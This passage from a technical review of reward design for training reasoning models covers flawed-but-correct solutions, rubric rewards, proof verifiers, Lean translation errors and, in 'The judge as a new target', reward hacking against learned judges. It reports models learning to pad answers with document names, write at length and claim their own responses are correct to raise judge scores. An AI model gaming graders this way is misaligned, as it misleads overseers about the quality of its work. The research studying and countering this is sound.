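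This scorer detected flawed positives with an F1 score of 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a model given only a list of the flaw types and 0.381 for a step scorer. But 17.6 percent of the solutions with a full 10 points were flawed, so a flawed positive can still earn the maximum reward.

The team trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with these scores as the reward. In 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, this copy produced at least one solution that Gemini accepted as sound for 62.6 percent of the problems, compared with 26.7 percent for the outcome-trained copy. Counting only final answers, the shares were 83.9 and 57.9 percent. Among the flawed solutions the team analyzed, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to more detailed solutions, which offer more opportunities for small slips.

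Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the training examples and judged the results. Human checks found that Gemini didn't favor the rubric-trained model's solutions. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of Gemini's grading, because the team didn't train a model on Gemini's grades without rubrics.

### Giving rubric credit only to right answers

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) combines a rubric with the answer check. Its training questions require a model to follow a chain of eight links between Wikipedia articles, which are mixed with distracting documents. The rubric score $r$ is the share of the people, places and other entities in the chain that a response mentions, divided by the highest share in its group of responses. A response with the right answer earns $0.7 + 0.3r$, and one with a wrong answer earns nothing.

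A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with this reward averaged 59.0 on five tests with long documents. The average was 57.1 when wrong answers could also earn rubric credit, and 53.7 with outcome rewards alone. With rubric credit for wrong answers, the model collected more total reward during training but got fewer answers right and mentioned fewer of the relevant entities. Lin and colleagues explain that such a reward encourages the model to list names from the documents instead of solving the problem.

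This reward tolerates flawed positives more than FAPO does. A lucky guess that mentions none of the entities gets a reward of 0.7. If all other right answers get 1, the guess has a negative advantage only when those answers outnumber wrong ones by more than 7 to 3. The rubric also counts only mentions, so it doesn't penalize a response that names every entity but connects them incorrectly.

### Training a verifier for proofs

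To build the proof verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues had experts grade proofs. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. They then trained a model to predict these grades.

The verifier could give a bad proof the correct low grade while describing an error that wasn't there. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the grade. Including the meta-verifier's score in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed equally accurate.

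The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. If $s$ is the verifier's grade, $s'$ the model's own grade and $m$ the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment, a correctly formatted response earns

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the model accurately describes what is wrong with it, and nothing if the model declares it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

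As the proofs improve, their errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. The team checks each new proof many times, has the meta-verifier confirm the reported errors, and uses the results as labels. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, according to expert graders. It repeatedly refined a large pool of proofs and checked each one up to 64 times, so the results reflect extensive search as well as training. Shao and colleagues compare the model with other companies' models, but not with a copy trained only on final answers.

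### Proofs that a program can check

When the reward depends on a machine-checked proof in a formal language such as Lean, the checker verifies the reasoning itself. A proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 has to use valid arithmetic, because Lean has no rule that allows crossing out the 6s. But GRPO also reinforces the informal reasoning a model writes before the proof, which Lean doesn't check.

Lean also guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a model asked for all real numbers $x$ with $x^2 = 4$ can answer "the set of all $x$ with $x^2 = 4$", and Lean accepts it. In the second, 12 candies are shared among children who get 4 each, and the problem is to find the number of children. The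 translation into Lean left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepts a proof for 6 as well as for the correct answer, 3.

If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts two, the translation must be wrong. The team trains its prover to find such cases with a reward of 1 for proving one answer and 2 for proving two different answers with the same proof. This test flagged 6.1 percent of the translations by three open-weight models and 1.8 percent of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. The true error rates may be higher, because the test misses translations that allow only a single wrong answer or that are too hard for the prover. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19 percent of the translations in a pilot study on graduate-level analysis changed the original meaning.

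Translating an informal solution into Lean can also repair its errors. Experts checked translations of students' proof steps for *LeanSide* (2026) and found that 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps were translated unfaithfully. In 12 cases, the software had fixed a small mistake, such as a missing matrix transpose, because the statement would not otherwise compile. A formal check can therefore accept a flawed solution after the translation has removed the flaw.

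### The judge as a new target

*RLVP* (2026), which proposes penalties for bad actions by AI agents, warns that a learned judge "simply moves the gaming problem into the judge itself". *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ random noise. As with an answer checker's systematic errors, the model can learn to exploit the bias, for instance by writing at length or praising its own answer. In an experiment in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to claim that its responses were correct. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims.

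In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how exploitation grows during training. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models check each rubric criterion that the judge newly counted as met. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Even with the strong judge, the rubrics rewarded completeness but did not capture losses in accuracy and concision, so judges without a rubric preferred the model's responses from before training.

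These experiments had no answer checker. Under FAPO and *LongTraceRL*, a judge that mistakenly accepts flawed reasoning can raise a solution's reward only if the final answer is right. But if two solutions reach the right answer and the judge accepts a persuasive flawed one over a terse sound one, the flawed solution gets the higher reward, whereas outcome rewards would score both the same.

Shao and colleagues retrain the judge to keep up with the model, while Mang and colleagues keep their scorer fixed and list this as a limitation. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates exploitation before training and repairs the rubric. Qian and colleagues' double-rollout method doesn't use a judge that the model could exploit, but it misses lucky steps that come before the cut.

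### Whether to tolerate flawed solutions early in training

Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives help a model that can't yet write sound solutions. When they gave flawed positives the same −1 as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but later did clearly better than with outcome rewards alone. They also compared milder penalties on a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Reward for a flawed positive | Discouraged when the ratio of sound to wrong exceeds | Score |
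|---|---|---|
| +1 (no penalty) | Never | 32.1 |
| +1/3 | 2 | 34.6 |
| 0 (FAPO's default) | 1 | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | 1/2 | 39.6 |

The paper's table lists 1/3 and −1/3 as penalty sizes, but the numbers fit the paper's formula only as rewards. The harshest of these penalties worked best, which suggests that FAPO's default tolerates flawed positives for too long, at least for this model.

Tolerating flawed solutions is riskier when sound ones are rare. In the earlier example, 30 percent of attempts use the unsound strategy A and 20 percent use the sound strategy B. Outcome rewards then raise A's logit 1.5 times as much as B's. With FAPO and a perfect judge, B's logit rises almost three times as much as A's, if training doesn't divide by the standard deviation. But if A starts at 48 percent and B at 2 percent, A's logit rises about eight times as much as B's, even with FAPO. The penalty discourages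 A only in groups where sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, and when B is at 2 percent, only 15 percent of groups of eight contain any sound solution.
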